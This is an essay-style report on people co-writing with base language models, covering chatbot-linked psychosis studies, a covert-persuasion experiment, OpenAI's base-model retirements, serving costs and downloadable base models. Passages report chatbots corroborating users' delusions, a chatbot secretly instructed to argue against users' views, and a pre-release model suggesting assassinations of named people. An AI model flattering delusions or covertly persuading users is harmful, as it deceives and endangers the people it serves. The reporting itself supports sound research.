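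Neither study can show how common such cases are, since both began with people who had reported them. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at one American medical centre. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. In 18 cases the chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms, and in three it seemed to bring on symptoms in someone previously healthy. The true number could be higher, because the search could find only cases that clinicians had recorded.

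The researchers also looked for cases in which a harmful story developed through repeated exchanges with the chatbot, the pattern that most resembles work in Loom. They found none, but they read medical notes rather than chat logs.

These records give mixed evidence on whether people can follow janus's advice that only resilient people should become cyborgs. Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, so they had no earlier episode to warn them. But 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, which suggests that asking about past treatment might identify many people at risk. Everyone in the study was already a patient, so the figures may not apply to the general population.

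It is also unclear how much chatbots contribute to these illnesses. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The causes are hard to separate in Shah and Morrin's (2026) case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, because the patient's mania was substance-induced but the chatbot also appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice.

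### How far this applies to base models

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that delusions develop when a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and invented facts. Base models also invent facts, but they should be less likely to flatter a user by default because they haven't had the post-training that rewards a model for pleasing people.

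A Loom user can bring the flattery back by keeping whichever completion praises their idea, which is roughly what human raters do when they reward agreeable answers. A base model also lacks a chat model's training to refuse dangerous requests or suggest that a distressed user seek help. The risk could therefore be lower or higher than with a chatbot, and nobody in these studies used a base model.

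Loom trees contain the completions a user rejected as well as the ones they chose. Researchers could study these trees to measure how often users keep text that agrees with them, and whether they do so more often as a session goes on.

### Persuasion

A model could also change a user's views without making them ill. One commenter on *Cyborgism* thought it seemed dangerous to talk to a language model for several hours at a time. Someone replied that this worry doesn't apply to base models, for the same reason that Kees and janus think such models don't steer the text. The same person conceded that it might apply to two of the post's proposals, which involve training on human feedback.

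Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested deliberate persuasion by chat models on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that was secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

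The covert arguments moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect was small but detectable on a broader three-question scale. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

Covert persuasion was weak partly because the subject never came up for four in ten people in the covert group. But even those who did encounter it changed their views far less than people who had the open conversation, perhaps because a brief mention is less persuasive than a sustained argument. Covert conversations where the subject came up included a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open ones.

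In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

This suggests that, for a cyborg, a slight bias in a base model's occasional remarks matters less than a long session devoted to one side of a question. Cyborgs often work in such sessions, reading arguments they have chosen themselves. The main experiment didn't measure how much such a session would strengthen a belief, because its chatbots argued against what people already thought.

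## How access to closed base models ended

OpenAI closed the last base models in its public API on 28 September 2026. An API is a service that lets outside programs, such as Loom, send prompts to a company's models. Users never had copies of these models, so they lost each one when the company stopped running it. OpenAI keeps a public record of its retirements, which includes these base models:

| Base model | Notice given | Closing date | Suggested replacement |
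|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023, later 4 January 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| ada, babbage, curie, davinci | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 | babbage-002, davinci-002 |
| babbage-002, davinci-002 | 26 September 2025 | 28 September 2026 | GPT-5 mini or GPT-4.1 mini |

In July 2023 OpenAI still offered its base-model users newer base models. By 2025 it could only suggest chat models.

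### The Codex shutdown

OpenAI had offered Codex, a version of GPT-3 for writing code, as a free trial since 2021. On a Monday in March 2023, it announced that it would close Codex that Thursday. In an email to customers, which a user posted in the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, OpenAI said that the newer GPT-3.5 models had become good at coding and told everyone to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model.

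That was reasonable advice for programmers, but people also used Codex for "all sorts of other purposes", as Willison (2023) noted in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*. One of its models, code-davinci-002, wrote prose as well as code, and janus describes it as the base model of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's other large GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, had been through post-training, so cyborgists who wanted a GPT-3.5 model without post-training had to use code-davinci-002. It could also take in 8,001 tokens at a time, about twice as many as the other two, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*.

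Janus used code-davinci-002 to write *Language Ex Machina*. Other users turned the model's poems into a book, *I Am Code*. The Pulitzer-winning poet Sharon Olds said the poems were good enough to get the model on the waiting list for a master's degree in creative writing.

Scientists had a different complaint, about reproducibility. In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimated that about 100 academic papers had used Codex, and warned that nobody would be able to reproduce them. They searched the abstracts of computer science papers for the model's name and got 96 results. They think this undercounts the total because it leaves out papers published elsewhere, though it may also include some that only discuss Codex.

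Switching to a newer model wouldn't solve the problem. If a researcher repeats an experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo and gets a different result, the original paper may be wrong or the two models may differ. Without the old model, the researcher can't tell which.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the protests by promising to keep supporting Codex for researchers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023), he said the company hadn't realised how much people liked it. A spokesperson defended the original decision to end Codex, saying it had always been a free and limited trial.

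Kapoor and Narayanan found the new arrangement opaque. Researchers had to fill in a form, and OpenAI didn't explain who qualified or how long access would last. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute failure on 2 June, so the model was still running ten weeks after the announced closure. Access also spread informally. The forum post *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access* invited AI safety researchers and creative writers to apply to use code-davinci-002 through an intermediary, and recommended using a loom.

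### The end of GPT-3 and its replacements

In July 2023, OpenAI gave six months' notice before closing the original GPT-3 models. It reported in the announcement, *GPT-4 API general availability*, that its chat interface already accounted for 97% of the use of GPT models through its API. The company wanted to free computing capacity and put most of its effort into chat, and it had no plans to publicly release new models through the older interface, which continued whatever text it was given.

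At the time, the chat interface didn't return token probabilities, though OpenAI was working on adding them. A cyborg who moved to it would therefore have lost some of Loom's features as well as the base model.

OpenAI also arranged for requests for "davinci" to go to davinci-002 automatically after the closing date. This kept customers' software running, but anyone who reran an old experiment under the old name would be testing a different model. Much of the early evidence for and against cyborgism depends on models that nobody outside OpenAI can now examine, so outside researchers can no longer repeat Reynolds and McDonell's translation tests on the original Babbage and Curie, or Padmakumar and He's essay experiment with the original GPT-3.

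The two replacement models lasted three years. OpenAI stopped letting customers train new versions of them in October 2024, and a year later announced that it would close a group of older models "with declining usage", including these two. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* confirms that both closed on schedule in September 2026. Customers who had trained their own versions could use them until 23 October, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. By November, OpenAI had removed both models from its list of upcoming closures.

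Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated machines that keep a closed model running, but they have to negotiate this with OpenAI's sales team. That might suit a company whose product depends on an old model, but it is unlikely to help a hobbyist who writes with a loom. Microsoft also sold access to OpenAI's models, but it gives January 2025 as the retirement date for davinci-002 and babbage-002 on its own service, 20 months before OpenAI closed them.

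### Who could use GPT-4's base model

OpenAI never made GPT-4's base model generally available, but it gave access to selected researchers. In *Researcher Access Grant*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an applicant reported that the application form included an option called "GPT-4 Base Access". The applicant complained that the form didn't offer GPT-4o mini, so the option must still have existed after that model came out in July 2024. The post doesn't show how many people received access.

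Janus was one of the people with access to base GPT-4. In *Impressions from base-GPT-4*, a discussion among people curious about the model, janus described using it but was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share its outputs. Readers therefore had few examples to check janus's descriptions against.

Janus reported generating four completions of 100 tokens at a time with the model and almost always finding one worth continuing. With earlier models, this had sometimes taken more than 100 attempts. Often all four completions were technically correct and insightful. Janus called the model "definitely useful" for alignment research that still lacks basic concepts, and expected that it would have allowed much more progress than GPT-3 did in 2020.

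GPT-4's base model was also harder to steer than earlier base models. With those, janus could bring about nearly any outcome by choosing among completions. GPT-4's base model sometimes settled on one interpretation of the prompt and kept to it even when janus added text that contradicted it. It was also less tolerant of incoherent prompts, and sometimes scolded the user for the gibberish and ended the text. Its poetic passages also drew janus away from the planned subject.

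These are one experienced user's impressions, but they raise a problem for the cyborgist argument that the person does the steering. If stronger base models predict a text's direction more confidently, choosing among their completions may give the person less control, even as the completions improve. Gwern thought this behaviour would make sense in a model that had learned more from its training data and could infer more from small details in a prompt. Wider access would have let others test whether this was a general pattern.

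Outside researchers also tested GPT-4's base model as a decision-maker in simulated international conflicts. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) found that, as the researchers expected, agents using the base model were significantly more unpredictable and more likely to escalate a conflict than those using the other models tested.

Less is documented about access to other companies' base models. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had a publicly available base model called "xlarge", according to the offer of proxy access to code-davinci-002. Anthropic and Google are not known to have offered public access to the base versions of Claude and Gemini, though either company may have arranged access privately.

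### Research programmes in late 2026

OpenAI still had a programme for researchers in 2026, but it no longer offered access to GPT-4's base model. Successful applicants received up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year on any publicly available model. They could spend the credits on the base model davinci-002 until it closed in late September, after which OpenAI had no publicly available base model.

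Other programmes offered chat accounts, credits or computing time. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten that were open to academic or non-profit researchers on 19 September 2026, including three from Anthropic that offered credits or seats. None was a programme for access to a closed base model, although computing time could help a researcher run a downloadable one.

Lavinda also found that six of the ten programmes didn't state how long access would last, and that winning an award doesn't guarantee being able to use it. Lavinda had received 25 places for a research team on a company's service, but university policy required a review even of free AI tools. The request produced an automatic ticket and no substantive reply in 18 days. This is only one case, but base-model access through an institution could face the same delay.

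### The reasons companies give

The companies' published explanations mostly concern demand and cost. OpenAI cited the popularity of chat and the declining use of older models. Anthropic, explaining why it retires chat models, says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number it serves. Its *Model deprecations* adds that retiring old models frees capacity for new ones.

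OpenAI's 2023 announcement also gave a security reason. The chat interface separates a developer's instructions from users' text, which makes it harder for a user to insert new instructions. This protection matters to a company building a customer-service bot, but much less to a person working alone in Loom.

Misuse is a stronger reason to restrict a base model, since it has no training to refuse harmful requests. The discussion of GPT-4's base model includes an account by Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 before its release. Labenz describes the version he tested as heavily trained with human feedback to be "purely helpful", so it was not a base model. When he played an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leading figures in AI and named them. The case shows the danger of a capable model without refusals, though a base model may be less dangerous in one respect, because it follows requests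 less reliably.

Tessera and Janus (2025), in *On Deprecations*, reply that closing old models does little to prevent misuse. Anyone can download models that other users have modified to remove refusals, and an attacker who wants a capable model will prefer a newer one. They cite a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers used its current coding agent. This is a good argument for keeping davinci-002 available, but it doesn't settle whether a company should release the base version of its newest model, which could combine current knowledge with no refusals.

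A company might also worry that competitors would copy a base model by training on its outputs. OpenAI doesn't give this reason in its retirement notices. It would hardly apply to a model as old as davinci-002, but it is a more plausible reason to keep a new base model private. Tessera and Janus accept that any outside organisation looking after old models would have to protect trade secrets about how those models were built.

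### What it costs to keep a model running

A model can be profitable even when demand for it is low. Antra Tessera and janus, both of Anima Labs, examined the costs in *Economics of Claude 3 Inference* after Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude 3 Opus from its API. Claude 3 Opus is a chat model, but a base model of the same size would need similar hardware.

They assume that the model has about a trillion parameters and needs 32 Nvidia H200 chips. With a large discount, they estimate the cost at $35 an hour. These chips could handle about 20 medium-length conversations at once. If Anthropic could start and stop the chips instantly, the service would break even with 7% of that capacity in use.

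In practice, loading such a large model may take from tens of seconds to minutes, so a company has to keep some chips ready for sudden demand. To estimate how much idle capacity this requires, the post uses 18 months of Tessera's own records and simulates many users with the same habits. The aim is to avoid exceeding 20 simultaneous conversations:

| Assumption about users | Users one group of chips can serve |
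|---|---|
| They work at independent times | about 250 |
| They tend to work at the same times of day | 75 |
| They also work in streaks over several days | 50 |
| They also become interested in the model at the same time | 25 |

Even with 25 users, the simulation produced hour-long outages a couple of times a week. Adding chips during busy periods improved the service but cost about 20% more. These figures depend on one unusually heavy user and on guesses about Anthropic's systems, but they show how a model can be profitable on average and still be inconvenient to serve.

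Automated experiments are harder to accommodate because they send thousands of requests at once. The post estimates that one large study would occupy a whole group of chips for 13 hours, but it bases this on 80,000 requests, while the study it describes has 20 versions of an experiment with 400 samples each, or 8,000 requests. At the lower number, the study would take about 80 minutes.

The larger cost may be the profit the company gives up by not using those chips for a popular model. The post puts this at $200,000 to $400,000 a month if Anthropic let researchers run experiments at normal commercial speeds. Claude Sonnet 4 produced that estimate, and the post presents it as speculation.

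### A separate track for researchers

Anthropic planned to review applications for continued API access to Claude 3 Opus. Tessera and janus suggested adding a second route without human review. Researchers would sign up automatically and pay the normal price, but could send only about five requests a minute. Anthropic would admit perhaps 100 to 200 new people a week and put the rest on a waiting list.

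Such a limit would suit most work in Loom. Five 80-word completions take about 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a user who requested five at a time would rarely have to wait. Getting 100 completions of the same passage would take 20 minutes. The limit would also prevent one automated experiment from using most of the service's capacity.

It wouldn't prevent hundreds of people from turning up on the same afternoon, which caused the outages in the simulation. The cap on new users would delay that problem, but at 100 a week the service would still have 1,000 users within ten weeks. Most would presumably use it much less than Tessera does, and according to the post, their fees should cover their costs.

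For the longer term, the post proposes that an independent non-profit run retired models on separate equipment. It estimates that costs could fall by 60% to 80% because researchers can tolerate queues and slow replies. The non-profit would hold the models' weights, the numbers a network learns in training, without publishing them. The same arrangement could work for base models, but only if a company trusted an outside organisation with their weights.

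### Promises to preserve old models

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models it later deploys for significant internal use. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz called these steps better than anything he had seen from other AI labs.

Anthropic doesn't mention base models in its promise to keep model weights. The base version of a Claude model isn't publicly released, so the promise would cover it only if Anthropic counted its own internal use of that version as significant. Keeping the chat version doesn't preserve the base model, because post-training has changed the weights.

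Preserving a model also doesn't guarantee access to it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website, and to API users on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it isn't committing to do the same for every model, though it hopes to make past models available again eventually. Tessera and Janus object that a model in storage can't answer new questions, and that being able to bring it back isn't the same as bringing it back. Researchers can use a stored model to reproduce an old result only if someone agrees to run it.

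## Running open-weight base models instead

Nobody can withdraw a base model that people have already downloaded. By late 2026 several developers offered base models for download, and the largest scored higher on exams than the closed models that cyborgists had lost access to. However, the largest need hardware that few people own, and many recent base models were trained on so much assistant-style text that they no longer behave much like GPT-3.

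### Which base models people can download

Most developers publish their models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers base versions of both its V4 models there. Alibaba's Qwen team offers smaller ones with 2 to 35 billion parameters. The American company Arcee AI has base models in three sizes, and its *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* describes the largest. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases its Olmo models with their training code, according to its *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B*.

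| Base model | Parameters | Used for each token | Licence | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | MIT | 800 GB |
| Kimi K2 Base | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Modified MIT | 500 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | all | Meta's own | 203 GB |
| Trinity-Large-TrueBase | 398 billion | 13 billion | Apache 2.0 | 199 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 284 billion | 13 billion | MIT | 142 GB |
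| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 35 billion | 3 billion | Apache 2.0 | 18 GB |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | all | Apache 2.0 | 16 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | all | Meta's own | 4 GB |

The MIT and Apache licences let anyone use, modify and sell the models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, added one condition to K2's licence, quoted in Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2". This condition hardly affects someone writing with a loom. The European Open Source AI Index, updated in August 2026, lists more base models, including the Swiss Apertus 70B and Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3.

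Developers don't always release the base version of their best model. When Moonshot AI compared K2 with other pretrained models, it had to use the older Qwen2.5-72B because Qwen hadn't published the base version of its 235-billion-parameter model. The Kimi K3 weights that Moonshot released in July 2026 are for what it calls an "agentic model". The open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 were all post-trained, so they don't replace the base models it closed.

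### Memory and hardware

A computer has to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a reasonable speed. The space they need, in bytes, is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers often use 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB. Rounding every weight to 4 bits, a form of quantisation, cuts this to about 203 GB but loses some accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter version shrinks from 16 GB to 4 GB, which fits in many laptops' memory.

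Actual file sizes can differ from the estimate. For example, basecompute's *Qwen3.5-2B-Base*, a 4-bit copy of Qwen's 2-billion-parameter base model, takes up 1.3 GB instead of the expected 1 GB, probably because the parameter count is rounded and some parts use more than 4 bits per parameter.

The computer also needs memory for the text it is working on. For a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model at 4 bits, ApX's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B* estimates 17.7 GB for the weights, 0.6 GB for about 8,000 tokens of context and 2.5 GB for the software. The total of 20.8 GB fits on a single 24 GB graphics card. At the same rate, the model's maximum context of 262,144 tokens would take about 21 GB by itself. The original Loom sends only the last 6,000 characters of a path, so its users rarely need to worry about memory for context.

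Most of the large models in the table are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of the network's many blocks. This saves time but not memory. Trinity-Large-TrueBase uses about 13 billion parameters for each token, but the next token may use different ones, so the computer has to keep all 398 billion in memory.

Connecting a small model to a loom is fairly simple. socketteer's instructions for the original Loom use llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. The user downloads a 4-bit copy of the Llama 3 8B base model, starts llama.cpp as a server on the same machine, and enters its local address in Loom's settings. Loom then sends prompts to that address instead of to OpenAI.

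The largest models need rented or shared hardware. Tessera and janus's discounted price for H200 chips comes to about $1.10 an hour each. Two of these chips have 282 GB of memory, enough to run Llama 3.1 405B at 4 bits with room for context. That would cost about $2.20 an hour at the discounted price, though an individual would probably pay more. DeepSeek publishes its larger base model mostly at 8 bits, which takes about 1.6 TB. The chat version is smaller because it stores some of its weights at 4 bits.

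### Hosted services and the settings a loom needs

A hosted service would spare users all this, but few people want base models. In one snapshot of DeepSeek's page on Hugging Face, the chat version of V4 Pro had 2.97 million downloads, about 260 times the base version's 11,400. Hosting companies have little reason to keep expensive chips ready for so few users.

In spring 2026, Hugging Face listed no company hosting the base version of Qwen's 35-billion-parameter model. Arcee AI offered the chat-ready version of its largest Trinity model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, but presented the TrueBase version as a checkpoint for researchers to study. FriendliAI, a hosting company, does include Ai2's 32-billion-parameter base model in its catalogue. Users who can't find a host can rent a machine and run the model with open-source server software such as vLLM.

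A loom needs a service that continues the exact text it receives. A service that wraps the prompt in a chat format, with markers for the user's turn and the assistant's, makes the model more likely to answer the text than continue it. Loom's block display and adaptive branching also need the probabilities of several possible next tokens, which some services don't return.

Default sampling settings can remove the variety that a cyborg wants. Ai2's example code for Olmo 3 sets top-p to 0.7, below the 0.95 that Gwern usually chose. At that setting, only "all" and "the" would remain as continuations of the earlier example "So long and thanks for", and retrying would never produce "your" or "that".

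A service can also change a setting the user has chosen. Moonshot AI multiplied the requested temperature by 0.6 on one version of its K2 service, to suit programs written for Anthropic's models. A request for a temperature of 1 would run at 0.6, and the chance of "that" would fall from 8% to about 3%. Moonshot disclosed this change. A user can detect an undisclosed one by sampling the same next token a few hundred times and comparing the results with the reported probabilities.

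### Chatbot text on the web

People wrote almost all of the web text that GPT-3 learned from. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, the public archive that supplied most of GPT-3's training text, and corrects for the errors of AI detectors. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

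The AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least-connected sites, such as those of small businesses, but on 11.6% of pages from the most-connected ones. A developer who favours well-known sites will therefore collect less of it. But Visokay and colleagues counted whole pages, so their figures don't measure what share of the words came from AI.

The best direct test found little sign that this text makes new base models talk like chatbots. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) compared two families of small models. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which was collected before chatbot transcripts were common, and OLMo 2 was trained on newer text that included some. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. It appears about 730 times in Dolma, a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text, or 0.28 times per billion tokens. The sample conversations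 used for OLMo 2's instruction tuning contain the phrase roughly 1,700 times, even though that collection is about 4,000 times smaller than Dolma.

The models' behaviour matched these counts. At the end of pretraining, OLMo 2's base model spoke as an AI in the first person in 1.8% of its continuations, even though the prompts were about consciousness and inner life. Instruction tuning raised this to 31.1%. Over all of pretraining, about three-quarters of the base model's first-person AI statements came in response to prompts that set up a story about a chatbot. Šekrst had expected the newer web text to teach the base model a chatbot's standard denials of having feelings, but reports that this prediction failed.

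The result covers models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and text from before most of the recent growth in AI writing. It also measures only whether a model calls itself an AI, and a base model could pick up the metaphors and paragraph structure common in chatbot writing without doing that.

People also write helpfully, so helpful-sounding text isn't proof of contamination either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified the pattern of internal activity that marks the assistant character in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Google's Gemma 2 27B. Strengthening that pattern in the base versions tended to make them write as helpful kinds of human.

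Training text about AI may matter more when a cyborg asks a base model to write an AI character. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models that researchers trained from scratch to see how writing about AI affects them. The researchers conclude that stories and warnings about misbehaving AI make a model more likely to misbehave when it plays an AI. When a researcher uses a recent base model to simulate a future AI, the output may partly reflect the alignment community's own fears.

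### Assistant data that developers add on purpose

Developers have a much larger effect when they put assistant-style text into the training data themselves. They often do this in mid-training, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as a phase between pretraining and post-training that uses more specialised data, often including code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. For example, the second stage of Olmo 3's training included instructions and worked reasoning alongside web pages and code. Most developers still call a model trained this way a base model.

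Qwen2.5 base models behave more like chat models than like GPT-3 in how they respond to questions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested base models on questions with and without a template that set up a conversation. The Qwen2.5 models did best with no template and tried to answer every question, while Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often when they had a suitable template.

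*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) attributes this to Qwen2.5's pretraining data, which mixed web text with questions and answers written by earlier Qwen chat models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also attributes it to synthetic (model-written) data. Neither paper tests this explanation by training a Qwen model without such data, though the explanation fits Qwen3's tendency to fall back on stock metaphors. Qwen trained the Qwen3.5 base model to use the markers that separate turns in a chat, so that developers could fine-tune it more efficiently.

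These changes help developers build agents. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared copies of one base model that received 100 billion tokens of mid-training, with or without records of agents at work, and then identical instruction tuning. Adding the records raised the final scores by 3.0 and 2.5 percentage points on two tests of fixing software and by 6.6 points on a test of using a command line. A company that sells coding agents has little reason to give up those gains for people who want a model that only continues text.

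Singh (2026), Arcee AI's head of pretraining, makes the same point in the conference talk *The Base Model is Dead*. According to Singh, web text made up about 85% of GPT-3's training data but only 15% of the data for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, because code, science and mathematics have taken its place. MAI-Thinking-1's developers avoided text written by other models, whereas Nvidia included chat-style questions and answers in Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data. Singh thinks developers now treat pretraining mainly as preparation for reinforcement learning. Even a base model trained without any assistant text may therefore have been trained on proportionally less of the fiction, argument and gossip that enabled GPT-3 to imitate such a wide range of writing.

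### Models with less assistant text

A few developers cater to people who want an older kind of base model. In its announcement *Trinity Large*, Arcee AI says that most models released as "base" contain some instruction data, and offers TrueBase as one that doesn't. Arcee saved TrueBase after 10 trillion of the planned 17 trillion training tokens, before it began lowering the learning rate. Developers usually switch to a more selective mix of data at that stage. The company also offers *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, a similar early copy of a 26-billion-parameter model that is much easier to run.

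TrueBase isn't free of machine-written text, however. Arcee AI made more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data for the full 17-trillion-token training set, mostly by having models rephrase existing text. The training phases after TrueBase used only 7 trillion tokens, so if Arcee used all the synthetic data, at least 1 trillion tokens of it must have gone into TrueBase. Rephrased web pages don't teach a model to answer requests, but they may make its prose more uniform.

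Another option is Olmo 3 32B, since Ai2 publishes copies of the model saved throughout training. A user can load the one from the end of the first stage by adding its name to the download command. This copy hasn't yet been through mid-training, which includes instruction and reasoning data. Cyborgists could also usefully compare it with the finished base model to see what mid-training changes.

The surest way to keep chatbot text out of a base model is to train it only on old writing. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Its base version is a 53.1 GB download under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*. That is about 32 bits per parameter, and a 4-bit copy would need only about 6.5 GB. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language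 Model from 1913*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of even older text. They filtered out later material and built a test of 2,344 historical events to test the model for knowledge from after its cutoff.

A model trained on text up to 1930 can continue an essay on free will or a ghost story, but its training text predates computer programs, so it would be poorly suited to alignment research. It may be most useful to cyborgism as a control. talkie-lm, which developed *talkie 13b*, also provides a modern base model with the same design and training computation. Giving both models the same story openings could show how much modern text, as opposed to post-training, affects the variety of a model's writing.

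Someone without access to a good base model can try to prompt a chat model into what janus calls "base model mode", but can't be sure how much of the assistant's taste remains.

### How the substitutes compare with the lost models

The best open base models have caught up in knowledge with the base models OpenAI withdrew. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, gives a rough comparison. OpenAI reported scores of 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. Arcee AI reports 78.5% for TrueBase, and labindex's *deepseek v4* gives 90.1% for DeepSeek's V4 base model. But adding questions and answers to pretraining data may raise such scores without making a model better at continuing an essay. The scores also can't show whether DeepSeek's model would match the insight janus found in GPT-4's base model.

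Choosing a purer base model also has drawbacks. TrueBase answered about 41% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, while the lightly post-trained version of Trinity Large scored 63%. That version was also trained on 7 trillion more tokens, so post-training explains only part of the gap. TrueBase can process 8,192 tokens at a time, about the same as code-davinci-002, whereas DeepSeek's V4 base models can process a million.

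Downloaded models are better than closed ones for reproducing results. A researcher can record exactly which weights an experiment used, and someone else can run them years later without a company's permission. The second researcher also needs to use the same quantisation, since a 4-bit copy can give different probabilities from the 16-bit original.

Running the model on the user's own computer also improves privacy. A loom tree may contain unpublished research, rejected ideas and private thoughts, and none of it has to leave the machine. Users who rent a server or use a hosted service lose some of this protection.

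The main drawback is therefore a trade-off between quality and convenience. A small model is private and almost free to run on a computer the user already owns, but it produces more completions that aren't worth reading. A larger one saves reading time but has to run on rented chips, which the user pays for by the hour, even while thinking. At $2.20 an hour, renting them for the nearly three hours it takes to read 40,000 words of completions would cost about $6, so for many researchers their own time would still be the larger expense.

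## Commercial tools that continue the writer's text

Companies were selling tools for human-steered continuation before the term "cyborgism" existed. In AI Dungeon, NovelAI and Sudowrite, a person writes some text, a model continues it, and the person keeps, edits or rejects the result. Their customers mostly write fiction and far outnumber loom users.

### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text-adventure game from Latitude. According to Latitude's *How to Play AI Dungeon*, players choose "Do" or "Say" to act or speak as their character, "Story" to add their own narration, and "Continue" to let the model continue the story without their input. They can also rewrite any passage, including those the model wrote.

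The Retry button generates another version of the latest passage. The player picks from the versions in a "Retry Stack", much as a Loom user chooses among siblings. Latitude's *What is “Erase to Here”?* describes a command for going back further, which deletes everything after a chosen point. Latitude liked the command partly because it added no clutter to the screen. The player can undo the deletion, but the story is still a single line with no map of its branches, the limitation that led janus to build Loom.

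The game launched in late 2019 on GPT-2 and moved in July 2020 to a version of GPT-3 trained further for adventure stories. Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) quotes Janelle Shane, who writes about AI, as saying that the best uses of GPT-3 would be "the human-edited and human-supervised ones".

Latitude later added chat models. By about the start of 2024, subscribers could use ChatGPT, which was the default for new subscribers for a time. But in a survey reported in Latitude's *About our Premium AI Models*, more than 75% of respondents preferred Mixtral, an open-weight model, to the other paid options. Latitude praised Mixtral for lacking ChatGPT's "moralizing tendencies" about violence and romance.

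By mid-2026 the game offered a mix of models, which Latitude lists in *AI Models and their Differences*. Two of the free models, Muse and Wayfarer Small 2, start from a base model by the French company Mistral. Most of Latitude's larger story models, including Harbinger and Nova, start from models already tuned to follow instructions. Gemma 31B is also instruction-tuned, according to the technical notes. Latitude calls it "a base Google model" only in the sense that nobody has trained it on stories.

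A model trained from a base model can still pick up chat-style writing. Latitude trained Muse on text written by other AI models, then used preference training to reduce clichés, even though preference training usually makes a model's outputs more alike.

Players still complain that retries are too similar. Latitude explains that the game generates the first few at the same moment, and suggests changing a word of the story before trying again. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because separate draws from the same probabilities should vary just as much whether the program makes them together or a minute apart. A model that puts most of its probability on a few continuations would also produce similar retries. Latitude's "Dynamic" options switch randomly between models to reduce repetition.

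Players also often complain that the model takes over their character. Latitude advises adding an instruction such as "don't write dialogue for NAME", and says that users like the Wayfarer Small model partly because it leaves the character's decisions to the player. These players want to control one character and be surprised by the rest of the story, whereas a cyborg is supposed to steer the whole text.

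### The 2021 dispute over content filters

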